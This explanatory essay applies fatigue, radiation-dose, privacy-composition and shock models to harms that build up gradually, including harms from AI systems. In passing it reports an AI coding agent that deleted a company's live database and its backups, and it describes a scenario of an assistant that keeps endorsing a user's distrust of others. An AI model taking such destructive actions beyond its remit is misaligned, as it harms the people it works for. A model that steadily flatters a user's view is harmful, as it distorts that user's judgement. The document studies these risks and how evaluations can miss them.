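# Modelling harms that accumulate gradually rather than arriving as single catastrophic events

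## What it means for a harm to accumulate

An accumulating harm comes from the combined effect of many actions or exposures, none of which need be serious alone. Metal fatigue and lead poisoning are examples. A single-event harm, such as an oil spill from a tanker running onto a reef, comes from one identifiable event large enough to cause it. Engineers, ecologists and economists have long modelled accumulating harms, and artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers have recently begun to borrow their methods.

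Two oil spills of similar size show the difference between a sudden harm and one that accumulates. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of crude, according to *What have been the largest oil spills in U.S. history*, from the US ocean and weather agency, NOAA. By August 1990 the United States had a new Oil Pollution Act. Meanwhile, at the Guadalupe oil field in California, the company Unocal had spent decades pumping diluent, a thin petroleum product much like diesel, down its wells, and its pipes leaked. California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Guadalupe Oil Field* puts the total loss at 12 million gallons, in at least 80 separate plumes. Spread evenly over forty years, that is about 800 gallons a day. The network had 158 miles of pipe, according to *Huge Oil Spill Cleanup Advances* in the Los Angeles Times, so each mile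 would have lost about five gallons a day. The total is uncertain, with estimates in Oil & Gas Journal's *Unocal goes to extremes to remediate two California petroleum spills* ranging from 202,000 to 476,000 barrels, or roughly 8.5 to 20 million gallons.

There is a similar pair of cases in AI. In April 2026 an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by choosing its own actions, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental body's log of AI incidents. In Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder traces everything to a single request to the cloud provider. The provider later recovered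 the data, apparently in full, and changed one rule so that customers can now undo any deletion for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Code can get a little worse each time an agent adds to it. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 36 programming problems that grow in stages, and made each agent build every new stage on its own earlier code. They measured "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. Such functions are hard to change safely. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. An agent can pass the tests for a new feature and still leave the program harder to extend.

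An average can worsen steadily even when most of the damage comes from a few large drops. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked 19 language models to edit documents and then reverse each edit, so that a perfect model would return the original. After 20 edits, the three strongest models had lost about 25% of the content on average, and the averages fell smoothly. In individual runs, however, most round trips came back nearly perfect, while a few lost 10 to 30 points or more at once and accounted for about 80% of all the loss. A check for large single drops would therefore catch most of this damage. It would catch much less of the erosion in code if the bad edits "compound slowly", as Orlanski and colleagues describe, although there could be large drops behind their averages too.

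### The minimal model

Five terms cover all these cases. A load is one action, exposure or stress that adds damage, such as a day's leak or a clumsy edit. The damage stock is the amount of damage present at a given time. The recovery rate is the share of that stock that disappears in each period without further action, as when bacteria break down oil in the soil. A threshold is a level of damage at which the system fails or changes its behaviour. The trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and states.

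The simplest useful model fits on a line:

S(t+1) = (1 − δ)S(t) + a

Here S(t) is the damage stock at step t, a is the damage added per step, and δ (delta) is the recovery rate, between 0 and 1. Environmental economists use the same rule for pollution, and the teaching notes *Chapter 9 Regulation Over Time* use a persistence rate β, equal to 1 − δ. If δ = 1, each load is gone by the next step, and economists call the pollutant a pure flow pollutant, while if δ = 0, all the damage remains.

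Starting from an undamaged system, S(0) = 0, and applying the rule again and again gives a sum in which older loads count for less:

S(t) = a[1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^(t−1)]

For any δ above zero, this equals (a/δ)(1 − (1 − δ)^t). As t grows, (1 − δ)^t approaches zero and the stock approaches a/δ.

Suppose the system fails once damage passes 30. With a = 1 and no recovery, damage reaches 30 after 30 steps and passes it on the next. If 5% of the stock heals each step, damage is 15.7 after 30 steps and 19.1 after 60. It levels off at 20, where the amount healed each step equals the new load, so the system never fails, however long the loads continue. LSE's *What is meant by ‘stock’ and ‘flow’* explains the same balance for greenhouse gases using a bathtub, in which the water stops rising when it drains as fast as it flows in.

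Doubling the load to 2 doubles the level to 40, and the stock passes 30 at step 28.

| Load per step (a) | Recovery rate (δ) | Long-run level | Stock after 30 steps | First step above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none; grows without limit | 30 | 31 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 15.7 | never |
| 1.6 | 0.05 | 32 | 25.1 | 55 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 40 | 31.4 | 28 |

The dividing line is a = 1.5, since 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. The system never fails if a is below this value, but fails late if a is slightly above it. A tester who watched the third case for 50 steps would see no failure. Limiting the size of single loads would not help either. A limit of 5, for example, would allow every load in the table, including those that lead to failure.

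The model also gives the total damage a load does over time. With δ = 0.05, one unit of damage added today leaves 0.95 units tomorrow, 0.9025 the day after, and so on, for a total of 20 units. Counting only today's damage leaves out 19 of them. According to *The Economics Of Stock Pollutants* (1995), the traditional economics of pollution made this omission by counting the damage from each period's flow and ignoring the stock. Discounting, which gives future damage less weight than present damage, also reduces the total, but by less. If each step into the future multiplies the weight by 0.91, the twenty units shrink to about seven. Lieb (2004), in *The Environmental Kuznets Curve and Flow versus Stock Pollution*, used this kind of neglect to explain why pollutants that do immediate damage tend to rise and then fall as countries grow richer, while pollutants that build up keep rising. In his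 model, a succession of short-sighted governments responds only to immediate harm.

### Four questions behind the numbers

Anyone who applies this model to a real harm has to decide how loads add up, whether damage heals, whether there is a threshold, and who can observe the stock. The equation alone includes assumptions about the first two but not the others.

The model counts each load the same whatever came before, which is often wrong. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, call accumulation "more than a count of small failures". An answer that a chatbot repeats may come to seem more credible. Details that a user gave for separate tasks can reveal far more once someone combines them, and the same exchanges in a different order may have different effects. The simplest way to model this is to let the load grow with the stock. If a = 1 +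 0.05S and δ stays at 0.05, existing damage makes each new load slightly worse. This feedback is hard to notice in any single step, but it fully offsets recovery because the two 5% terms cancel. The stock climbs by one at every step and reaches 30 on step 30, whereas without the feedback it would have levelled off at 20.

Recovery determines whether any load is safe. If δ = 0, any load, however small, eventually pushes the accumulated harm past any threshold. Recovery also determines how much a lower starting level helps. Orlanski and colleagues found that telling agents to write clean code lowered the initial erosion but left the rate of decline unchanged, at about 1.3 percentage points per stage. In the model's terms, the instructions reduced S(0) but did not change a. Without recovery, a lower S(0) only delays crossing the threshold, while with recovery its effect fades over time and the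 long-run level is a/δ regardless.

The modeller chooses the threshold of 30; it does not follow from the equation. Without a threshold, harm grows with the stock, and removing any load does some good. With one, 30 loads may do no visible harm and the thirty-first, identical to the rest, may bring the system down. An investigator who looks only for the event that preceded the failure will find the last load, even though all 31 contributed. Some systems also show hysteresis, meaning that damage must fall well below the level that caused the change before the change can be undone.

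S can also build up out of public view. At Guadalupe, the diluent floated underground on top of the water table, according to NOAA's *Guadalupe Beach; Guadalupe, California*. Unocal had stopped injecting it by 1990, but the stock was still in the ground. The public took notice in the early 1990s, when surfers complained of coming out of the waves covered in oil, the Los Angeles Times reported.

The difficulty is worse with people, because the stock may be a belief or a habit. Li and colleagues imagine a user who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is kind, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the assistant keeps endorsing the same interpretation, and the user finds it harder to consider others. They present this as a scenario to investigate and do not claim that assistants generally behave this way. A reviewer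 who samples one reply sees nothing wrong, and the user may not notice the drift either. A researcher who measured the drift would still have trouble establishing cause. If someone grows lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, the loneliness may have driven the use, or both.

### Why AI developers tend to look at one action at a time

Four ideas recur wherever people try to make AI systems safe, and in ordinary use each directs attention to a single act or event.

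An AI agent is now usually a language model with access to tools. It runs a command or edits a file, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Because it works in discrete steps, the natural safeguard is to check whether each action should be allowed. This check works well for a command to delete the database, but it would nearly always allow a slightly clumsy edit, even the four-hundredth.

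A reward is the number that training pushes an agent to maximise. In the textbook version, the agent receives a reward after each action, calculated from that action and the current state of its surroundings. If the designer leaves accumulated damage out of that state, the load that breaks the system earns the same reward as the first load. Developers can instead give one reward for the finished task. That reward applies to the whole run, but it reflects only what the grader checks and misses damage that surfaces after the run.

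An evaluation gives the system set tasks and scores what it does. Testers have good reason to score single outputs. They can copy a dangerous answer, show it to colleagues and try the same prompt the next day, whereas measuring how a user changes over three months requires a baseline, a comparison group and the full three months of observation. Most tests also start afresh, which amounts to resetting S to zero each time. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a paper on emotional harms from chatbots, finds that existing safety evaluations mostly cover harm from a single reply, while harm from prolonged exposure may involve no single reply that a tester could flag. Longer tests do not automatically solve this because, as Li and colleagues point out, a test may run for several turns and still grade only the last answer.

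Some evaluators keep the whole record. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) describes tests of an AI agent in which evaluators logged the user's messages, the agent's actions, every tool call and its output, and the final response. An automated judge and human reviewers then assessed each run as a whole. Such a log is enough when the damage is to files and accounts. When the damage is to a person, the log shows what contributed to the harm but not how much has accumulated. Li and colleagues therefore define a trajectory to include changes in the people and institutions involved.

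A threat model describes how a harm could come about, through which steps, and where someone could stop it. Threat modelling comes from computer security, where there is typically an attacker, a way in and a moment of breach. It suits the PocketOS deletion well, because the dangerous step was an immediate, irreversible delete, which a 48-hour delay blocks. At Guadalupe, one day's leak was much like the next, so there was no decisive step for an analyst to find, and the things to control were the rate of loss and the total.

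Discussion of the gravest AI risks long had the same bias towards events. The philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, as "a single decisive event". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger brings it down. Other writers have since described gradual disempowerment, a lasting loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of both ideas, treats them as a new class of scenario but judges their forecasts rather unlikely.

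## Rules for adding up damage from many small loads

In the minimal model, every load is the same size. A real bridge carries cars, buses and the occasional very heavy lorry, so an engineer estimating its remaining life needs a way to add up the damage from different loads. The rule engineers still use most comes from research on metal fatigue, the slow cracking of metal under repeated stress. It treats each load as using up a share of the structure's life and adds the shares.

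### The Palmgren–Miner rule

The shares come from laboratory tests. A technician takes identical specimens, stretches or bends each one back and forth at a fixed stress, and counts the cycles until it breaks. That count, N, is small for a heavy stress and large for a light one. Garic (2023), in *FFS Forum*, gives the example of a steel that should last about 40,000 cycles at 30,000 pounds per square inch. Ten thousand of those cycles would use up a quarter of its life. If the same piece also goes through 100,000 cycles at a lighter stress, for which N is 400,000, it loses another quarter. In general,

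D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … = Σ n/N

where n is the number of cycles at each stress, and the part should fail when D reaches 1.

Arvid Palmgren, an engineer at the Swedish bearing maker SKF, published the idea in 1924. He applied it only to bearings, and according to Garic it became widely known only after Milton Miner took it up in 1945. In *Cumulative Damage in Fatigue*, Miner assumed that damage depends on the net work a specimen absorbs, and reported tests on an aluminium alloy that supported the rule.

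In the minimal model's terms, one cycle adds a = 1/N to the damage stock, the threshold is 1 and the recovery rate is zero. *Nonlinear Analysis of Gear-Fatigue-Damage Under Variable Load*, a study of gear teeth, sets out the assumptions that every cycle at a given load level does the same damage, and that it does so regardless of the damage already there. The order of the loads therefore does not matter, and a heavy load cannot change the effect of a later light one.

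These assumptions are stricter than the arithmetic needs. The rule still holds if existing damage makes later loads more harmful, as long as it does so in the same proportion for heavy and light loads. Damage then accelerates towards the end of life, but the tests used to measure N included the same acceleration, so the shares still add up to 1 at failure. The rule fails when damage changes how harmful the loads are relative to each other. For instance, a small crack might barely change the harm a heavy load does while making light loads far more harmful.

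### When order matters

Hectors and De Waele (2021), in *Cumulative Damage and Life Prediction Models for High-Cycle Fatigue of Metals*, report that Miner's rule tends to predict too short a life for metals when light loads come before heavy ones, and too long a life when the heavy ones come first. Its predictions were worst under random loading, where predicted lives were quite often ten or more times too long.

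One explanation divides a fatigue life into the time a crack takes to form and the time it takes to grow. The crack takes nearly all of the life to form under a light load but forms early under a heavy one. Heavy loads applied first therefore leave a crack that light loads alone would have taken most of the life to produce. Manson and Halford (1980), in *Practical Implementation of the Double Linear Damage Rule and Damage Curve Approach*, used this explanation but warned against taking it literally, because specimens that had reached the calculated end of crack formation showed no measurable cracks.

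In 1954 Marco and Starkey proposed raising each share of life used to a power, D = (n/N)^x, where the exponent x depends on the stress. Setting x = 1 gives Miner's rule. They offered no formula for x, which Hectors and De Waele say severely limited the rule's practical use. Manson and Halford later supplied one, fitted to crack growth. Leaving out the tiny defects present at the start reduces it to x = (2/3)N^0.4.

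If a heavy load causes failure after N₁ = 1,000 cycles and a light one after N₂ = 100,000, the exponents are about 10.6 and 66.7. Both damage curves therefore stay close to zero for most of the life and then rise steeply, with the light-load curve rising later. After 500 heavy cycles, half the life at that load, D is only about 0.0007.

Switching to the light load does no damage itself, so D stays the same. The light-load curve reaches that D at a life fraction of 0.5^(10.6/66.7), or 0.896. The part behaves as if light cycles had already used up 89.6% of its life, leaving 10.4%. Under Miner's rule, 50% would be left.

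In the opposite order, 50,000 light cycles come first and the ratio of exponents turns over. Since 0.5^(66.7/10.6) is about 0.013, the part still has 98.7% of its heavy-load life. Both results follow from a single equation for the life left at the second level:

n₂/N₂ = 1 − (n₁/N₁)^((N₁/N₂)^0.4)

The order of the loads matters only if their damage curves differ. If every load had the same exponent, even a large one, the equation would reduce to Miner's rule. The value 0.4 comes from fitting data. Manson and Halford judged that anything from 0.3 to 0.5 would give much the same results, but in this example, raising the value from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the light-load life left after the heavy cycles from 16% to 7%.

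Manson and Halford replaced the curves with pairs of straight lines for parts that have been through thousands of changes of load, where following curves is tedious. They called this method the double linear damage rule. Each load level gets two lives, one for each phase of damage. The analyst applies Miner's rule to phase one until the shares add up to 1, then does the same for phase two. In the example, the heavy load's 1,000 cycles split into 111 for phase one and 889 for phase two, and the light load's 100,000 split into about 79,400 and 20,600.

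| Rule | Light cycles left after 500 heavy ones | Heavy cycles left after 50,000 light ones |
|---|---|---|
| Palmgren–Miner | 50,000 | 500 |
| Damage curve | 10,400 | 987 |
| Double linear | 11,600 | 930 |

Manson and Halford compared the rules using data from other researchers, who had tested an aluminium alloy fifteen times under each of nine mixtures of three load levels. Miner's rule overestimated life by 37% on average and the double linear rule by 12%. These mixtures were a mild test because one load level did most of the damage in each.

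### Why engineers keep the simple rule

By 1998, Fatemi and Yang could sort the competing theories into six families in *Cumulative fatigue damage and life prediction theories*, and researchers have added many more theories since. Hectors and De Waele observe that each new model seems to outperform the ones its inventors compare it with. They found almost no independent comparisons, and most models had been checked against only small sets of data. In some metals, heavy loads followed by light ones do not cause more damage than the reverse order, which undermines the many models that assume they always do.

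A better model would also require the order of the loads, which designers rarely know. The designer of a gearbox, for example, can usually estimate only how many heavy and light loads it will meet over its life. Those totals are enough for Miner's rule, which standards for steel buildings, offshore structures and gears still use.

Engineers allow for the rule's errors with a safety margin. Slange, Deul and colleagues (2026), in *Effective notch stress, random fatigue limit, and non-linear damage accumulation*, note that welded joints fail at values of the damage sum D both above and below 1, and that design codes often limit D to 0.5 or 0.2. They suspect that these limits rest more on judgement than on reliability calculations, although their own model, fitted to about 480 tests under varying loads, also leads to 0.2. A limit of 0.2 would not cover a tenfold error, with failure at D = 0.1,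 unless the designer also used a cautious value for N, the number of load cycles to failure.

### Loads too small to do damage alone

Some metals, including steel, seem to survive any number of cycles if the stress stays below a level called the fatigue limit. Miner's original rule treats N as infinite below this limit, so even a billion small cycles add nothing to D.

Ignoring loads below the fatigue limit is safe only if that limit doesn't change. The gear study describes Suchandt's experiments on gears that already had a crack at the root of a tooth. Their fatigue limit was 40% lower than that of undamaged gears, and he concluded that only loads below half the original limit could count as harmless for the whole service life. Manson and Halford likewise warned that faint vibrations, which might count as harmless under Miner's rule, could be very damaging in a part that also carries heavy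 loads.

Slange and colleagues built the decline into their model. Their best estimate implies that a welded joint one tenth of the way to failure has already lost 28% of its original limit. The estimate is uncertain because few tests under varying loads last long enough to show what happens at such low stresses. The 95% confidence range for the loss is 11% to 78%.

The same thing happens in the minimal model, which has no cracks. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 30 and a recovery rate of 5%, a load of 1 never caused failure, so its N is infinite, while a load of 2 caused failure at step 28. Miner's rule therefore predicts that the system can take 40 steps at load 1 and still last 28 steps at load 2. But the damage stock has reached 17.4 after those 40 steps, and the system fails after only 16 steps at load 2, 12 fewer than the rule predicts.

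Engineers have two common ways of giving small loads a finite N. Above the fatigue limit, N is roughly proportional to 1/L^k, where L is the load and k is a constant of the material. "Elementary Miner" uses the same formula below the limit. Haibach's version replaces k with 2k − 1 there, so N rises faster as loads shrink. Suppose k = 3, N is 10 million at the limit, and a part goes through 10 million cycles at 80% of the limit. D is then zero under Miner's original rule, 0.33 under Haibach's version and 0.51 under Elementary Miner.

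Experiments have not settled which is best. The gear study describes Elementary Miner as often very conservative, while Hectors and De Waele report that both adjustments still overestimate life in most experiments with varying loads. No laboratory can run a test for ever, and Slange and colleagues write that the existence of a true limit "will remain a hypothesis anyway and difficult to prove".

### The dispute over small doses of radiation

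Radiation protection has the same problem with people, and the answer affects the law. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, the chance of developing cancer rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. Doses therefore add up over the years and across a population. If 10,000 people each receive 0.1 rem (a unit of radiation dose), the total is 1,000 person-rem, the same as if 1,000 people each receive 1 rem. The model predicts the same number of extra cancers in both groups. A model with a threshold at 10 rem would predict no extra cancers in either group.

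Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* (2025) argues against LNT. Its review found that studies had consistently failed to show statistically significant harm from doses below 10 rem at low dose rates. That could mean there is a threshold, but it could also mean that LNT is right and the effect is too small to detect. At a tenth of the dose, LNT predicts a tenth as many extra cancers against the same background, so a study needs roughly a hundred times as many people to detect them. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that it is much harder at doses below a few tenths of a rem to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer.

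The laboratory's qualification about low dose rates also matters, because a plain sum of doses leaves out how quickly they were received. If the same dose does less harm when it is spread over years, the body is probably repairing some of the damage between exposures, and the total dose alone can't predict the harm.

Under LNT, every reduction in dose does some good, however low the dose. US regulators therefore required nuclear operators to stay below the legal limits and also to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defended the model in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021), rejecting three petitions against it. President Trump then issued a 2025 executive order telling the agency to reconsider. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its rules, on the grounds that LNT may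 lead to excessive caution at low doses. It expects the change to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. The Department of Energy had already dropped the principle, according to the American Institute of Physics.

The proposal keeps LNT for a narrower range of uses, rather than replacing it with a threshold, and leaves the existing dose limits unchanged, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the proposal, points out in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the agency confirmed the science behind LNT while proposing to drop ALARA, the principle based on it.

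AIP reports that the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost for extra protection. At that rate, sparing a workforce 1,000 person-rem would justify spending up to $5.2 million. A flat price makes sense only if every rem does the same expected harm, as LNT assumes. If doses below some threshold did no harm, avoiding them would be worth nothing.

### Privacy, where the addition rule is a theorem

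Researchers who study fatigue and radiation have to find out by experiment whether damage adds up, but in differential privacy, a branch of computer science, researchers have proved the addition rule.

Suppose a hospital wants to answer statistical questions about its patients without exposing anyone's record, so it adds random noise to each answer. Its method is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. For two sets of records x and x′ that differ by one person, and any set of answers Y,

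P[M(x) is in Y] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) is in Y]

where M is the noisy method. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105. A single answer therefore gives an attacker very little evidence about whether a particular patient is in the data.

An attacker learns more from a hundred questions than from one. The probability of the whole list of answers is the product of the probabilities of each answer given the earlier ones. One person's record can change each of these probabilities by a factor of at most e^0.1, so it can change the product by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000. The exponents add, which makes the total privacy loss 100 × 0.1 = 10. This rule, called basic composition, holds whatever the order of the questions, and even if the attacker chooses each one after studying the previous answers, because the noise the hospital adds limits how much each answer reveals regardless of what came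 before. Miner had to assume that kind of independence from history.

A cost of 10 is the worst case, in which every answer leaks as much as it can in the same direction. In practice the noise makes some answers point the attacker the wrong way, and the leaks partly cancel. Advanced composition, which Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010, takes advantage of this. The hospital accepts a small probability, δ′, that the stated limit will not hold. (This δ′ has nothing to do with the recovery rate.) The total cost of k questions is then at most

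ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

For a hundred questions at ε = 0.1, with δ′ = 0.00001, the two terms are 4.80 and 1.05. The total is about 5.9, and the factor of 22,000 falls to about 350. For short lists, the simple sum used in basic composition is lower. With ten questions, it gives 1.0, while the advanced formula gives 1.6. The advanced formula gives the lower total from 29 questions onward. Since both limits are valid, the hospital can use whichever is lower.

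The hospital can also stop answering once the total reaches a limit set in advance, much as a damage budget would limit an AI agent over a whole run. But the hospital cannot take an answer back, so the recovery rate is zero. The theorem also doesn't show how large a total is too large, because it limits what an attacker can learn about a patient, while the harm depends on what the attacker does with that information.

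### What carries over to AI harms

Miner's rule is most useful here for its common unit. An AI agent may do several kinds of minor damage in one job, and dividing the amount of each kind by the amount that would ruin the work on its own makes them comparable. For documents, researchers could measure N, the number of edits that ruins the text, much as engineers do. The experiments by Laban and colleagues already resemble a fatigue test, since they apply edit after edit to the same text. If a document counts as ruined once it has lost a quarter of its content, N is about 20 edits for the three strongest models they tested. Because documents are easy to copy, researchers could also easily test for order effects by giving one copy its heavy edits first and another its light ones first. An average N would still hide the few large drops that caused most of the loss, and handling those requires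 a model in which damage arrives at random.

Some comparisons can be made without knowing N. If a new version of a chatbot gives half as many misleading answers of a given kind, those answers contribute half as much to D. Comparing different kinds of answers requires the ratio of their Ns. For example, a developer who removes one blatant falsehood but lets through fifty slightly slanted answers has to know how many slanted answers do as much damage as one falsehood to tell whether the total damage fell.

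The cracked gears suggest that testing AI systems only from a fresh start can miss some harms, because a load that is harmless to an undamaged system may still harm one that is already damaged. An edit that is safe in tidy code might break a program full of tangled functions. A reply that has no effect on a confident user may also affect one who already relies on the chatbot's judgement. For people this is only an analogy, but testers could check it by including users who are already heavily dependent on the chatbot.

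For social damage, the values of N are unknown. Nobody knows how many flattering replies it takes to spoil a person's judgement, or how many fabricated news stories a town can absorb before its residents stop believing the real ones. Slange and colleagues fitted their basic curve for welded steel to about 3,000 tests, on specimens that either broke or did not. Researchers have not agreed on a unit of load for public trust or on what counts as failure, and they cannot test towns until they fail. The load also changes with each new model. Suppose someone guessed the values of N and calculated that trust had reached D = 0.3. If every guess were wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the true figure would be either 0.03, which would be little to worry about, or 3, which would mean that the failure should already have happened.

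## Random damage and the time to failure

The Palmgren–Miner rule gives a fixed life once the loads are known, but real loads vary in size and come at irregular times. In shock models, damage arrives in random jumps. Gut (2001), in *Mixed shock models*, illustrates the two classical kinds with the basement of his home in Uppsala. In August 1997 about an hour of extremely heavy rain flooded it, and a year later a few days of fairly heavy rain, on and off, flooded it again. The first flood fits an extreme shock model, in which the system fails as soon as one shock exceeds a threshold. The second fits a cumulative shock model, in which the system fails when the sum of the shocks exceeds a threshold.

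### Predictable sums, unpredictable extremes

Suppose shocks arrive at random, one a week on average, and each adds an amount of damage drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Small shocks are then more common than large ones, and the chance of one larger than x is e^(−x). The damage never heals, and the system fails when the total passes 100.

Failure takes about a hundred shocks. Over that many, large and small shocks mostly average out, and so do long and short gaps. Gut shows that as the threshold L rises, the failure time divided by L settles at μ_Y/μ_X, where μ_Y is the mean gap between shocks and μ_X is their mean size. Here that gives 100 weeks. (The exact mean is 101, because the last shock usually carries the stock a little past the threshold.) The scatter around this value approaches a normal distribution with variance

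Lγ²/μ_X³

where γ² is the variance of μ_X·Y − μ_Y·X, for a gap Y and a size X. In the example γ² = 2, so the variance is 200 and the standard deviation is about 14 weeks. Irregular timing and irregular sizes each contribute half the variance. The mean grows in proportion to L but the standard deviation only with its square root, so a threshold of 10,000 would give a life of about 10,000 weeks, give or take 141.

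Now suppose small shocks do no lasting damage, but any shock larger than 4.6 destroys the system. One shock in a hundred is that large, so the mean life is again 100 weeks. Random variation no longer averages out, because a single shock causes the failure. The failure time is exponential, with a standard deviation equal to its mean, 100 weeks. Gut gives the exponential distribution as the general limit when fatal shocks are rare, whatever the distribution of shock sizes.

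An exponential failure time is memoryless. With a mean of 100 weeks, a system that has survived 90 weeks will last another 100 on average, the same as a new one. In the cumulative model, a system that has survived 90 weeks will last only about 16 more on average, and measuring the stock gives a more precise estimate. If the stock is at 75, failure is about 26 weeks away, with a standard deviation of 7 weeks. If it is at 95, failure is about 6 weeks away, with a standard deviation of 3 weeks.

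### When both causes compete

In Gut's mixed model, a system can fail in either way, and whichever cause comes first destroys it.

If the example system has both thresholds, 100 for total damage and 4.6 for a single shock, accumulation will destroy it at around week 100 unless a fatal shock comes earlier. The chance of no fatal shock in 100 weeks is e^(−1), or 37%, so about 63% of failures come from a single shock. The mean life is 100 × (1 − e^(−1)), or about 63 weeks, and the standard deviation is about 36 weeks. These are limiting values for high thresholds, but they are close enough here.

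| Model | Mean life (weeks) | Standard deviation (weeks) | Failed by week 50 | Failures from a single shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 100 | 14 | under 0.01% | none |
| Extreme | 100 | 100 | 39% | all |
| Mixed | 63 | 36 | 39% | 63% |

A count of failures by cause can mislead here. Removing the fatal shocks would raise the mean life to 100 weeks, but so would removing the accumulation, which causes far fewer failures. Anyone who reviewed the mixed system at week 50 would find that single shocks had caused practically every failure so far, although accumulation would eventually destroy more than a third of the original systems.

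### Where the predictions break down

The 100-week figure relies on the law of large numbers, which requires the shocks to have a finite mean. The normal scatter also requires a finite variance. Some heavy-tailed distributions, in which very large shocks are rare but still matter, fail one or both conditions. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) contrasts the usual build-up of small shocks with catastrophes in which one large shock causes ruin. For an important class of heavy-tailed distributions, the sum of the shocks is about as likely to exceed a very high level as the largest single shock is.

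For example, keep the mean shock at 1 but let the chance of a shock larger than x be (3x)^(−1.5), for x above one third, which makes the variance infinite. The chance that some single shock exceeds 100 within the first 50 weeks is about 1%, whereas the original cumulative system had less than a 0.01% chance of failing that early. A smaller jump could be enough, since ordinary shocks will already have used up part of the margin. Under *the principle of a single big jump*, the process typically follows its average course until one jump covers the remaining distance. The AI edits that Laban and colleagues tested, where a few large drops caused most of the loss, may be closer to this case than to steady accumulation.

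The calculation also treats the shocks as independent. Goyal, Finkelstein and Hazra (2021), in *On history-dependent mixed shock models*, point out that more shocks in the past often mean more in the future, and they use a process in which the rate of shocks rises with the number so far. If each shock in the example added 0.01 a week to the original rate of one a week, the expected total would reach 100 after about 69 weeks instead of 100 weeks. The effect would be much the same if the shocks grew larger instead of more frequent. If each were on average 1% bigger than the last, the expected total would pass 100 at the seventieth shock.

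Shocks can also hit several parts of a system at once. Disk arrays keep enough spare information to rebuild the contents of a failed drive, but this protection can fail if several drives fail together. In *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), shared shocks changed the simulated chance of data loss from a ten-drive array by a factor of 2.3 to 6.0, depending on their assumed size. The experiment could not determine their true size.

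Finally, damage may change how the system responds to the next shock. Mercier and Pham (2014), in *A random shock model with mixed effect*, give the example of a cable car. Its cable slowly corrodes and weakens from fatigue, its pulley can fail suddenly, and every trip strains both. In their model, a shock that does not destroy the system adds to its damage and raises the rate of sudden failures. The threshold, meaning the size of shock needed to cause failure, can also change. Cirillo and Hüsler (2010), in *Generalized extreme shock models with a possibly increasing threshold*, build on earlier work in which a large but survivable shock lowers the threshold. They also allow such a shock to raise it, since running in a new turbine can make it stronger at first.

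Bian and Wang (2026), in *Reliability assessment of interactive competing failure processes under the generalized Pólya shock*, combine several of these effects. Each shock adds damage and speeds up later wear, while wear makes the system more vulnerable to shocks. The mixed model's division of failures by cause becomes less clear, since a shock may be fatal only because years of wear have lowered the threshold, much like the trigger event in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

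### Gradual wear, healing and measurement

Corrosion and abrasion build up gradually rather than in distinct jumps. Mazzuchi, van Noortwijk and Kallen (2007), in *Maintenance Optimization*, recommend a shock process for sporadic damage and a gamma process for gradual damage from continuous use. In a gamma process, the damage added over any period is drawn at random from a gamma distribution. It is never negative and does not depend on earlier damage. Reliability engineers have used the process since 1975, according to van Noortwijk's *A survey of the application of gamma processes in maintenance* (2009).

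In a Wiener process, damage can fall as well as rise. The change in damage over a time t is normally distributed with mean μt and variance σ²t. If μ is positive, the time until damage first reaches the threshold L, called the first-passage time, has mean L/μ and variance Lσ²/μ³. Setting μ = 1 and σ² = 2 matches the weekly average and variance of the shock example, and gives the same mean time to failure of 100 weeks, with the same standard deviation of 14 weeks.

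The processes still differ in what we can infer from a measurement. Under a gamma process, a stock below the threshold of 100 today has never been above it, so the chance of surviving to week t is the chance that the stock is below the threshold in that week. Under a Wiener process, the stock may have crossed the threshold and come back. With these values, it has a net fall in about 24% of weeks.

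A gamma process never decreases, so an analyst who chooses one assumes that the system cannot heal and must attribute any drop in the readings to measurement error. A Wiener process allows drops, but a good fit does not show whether the system healed or the measurements were wrong. Its drops also differ from recovery in the minimal model. There, a fixed share of the stock disappears each period, so recovery is larger when the stock is larger, whereas a Wiener process is as likely to fall when the stock is 5 as when it is 95.

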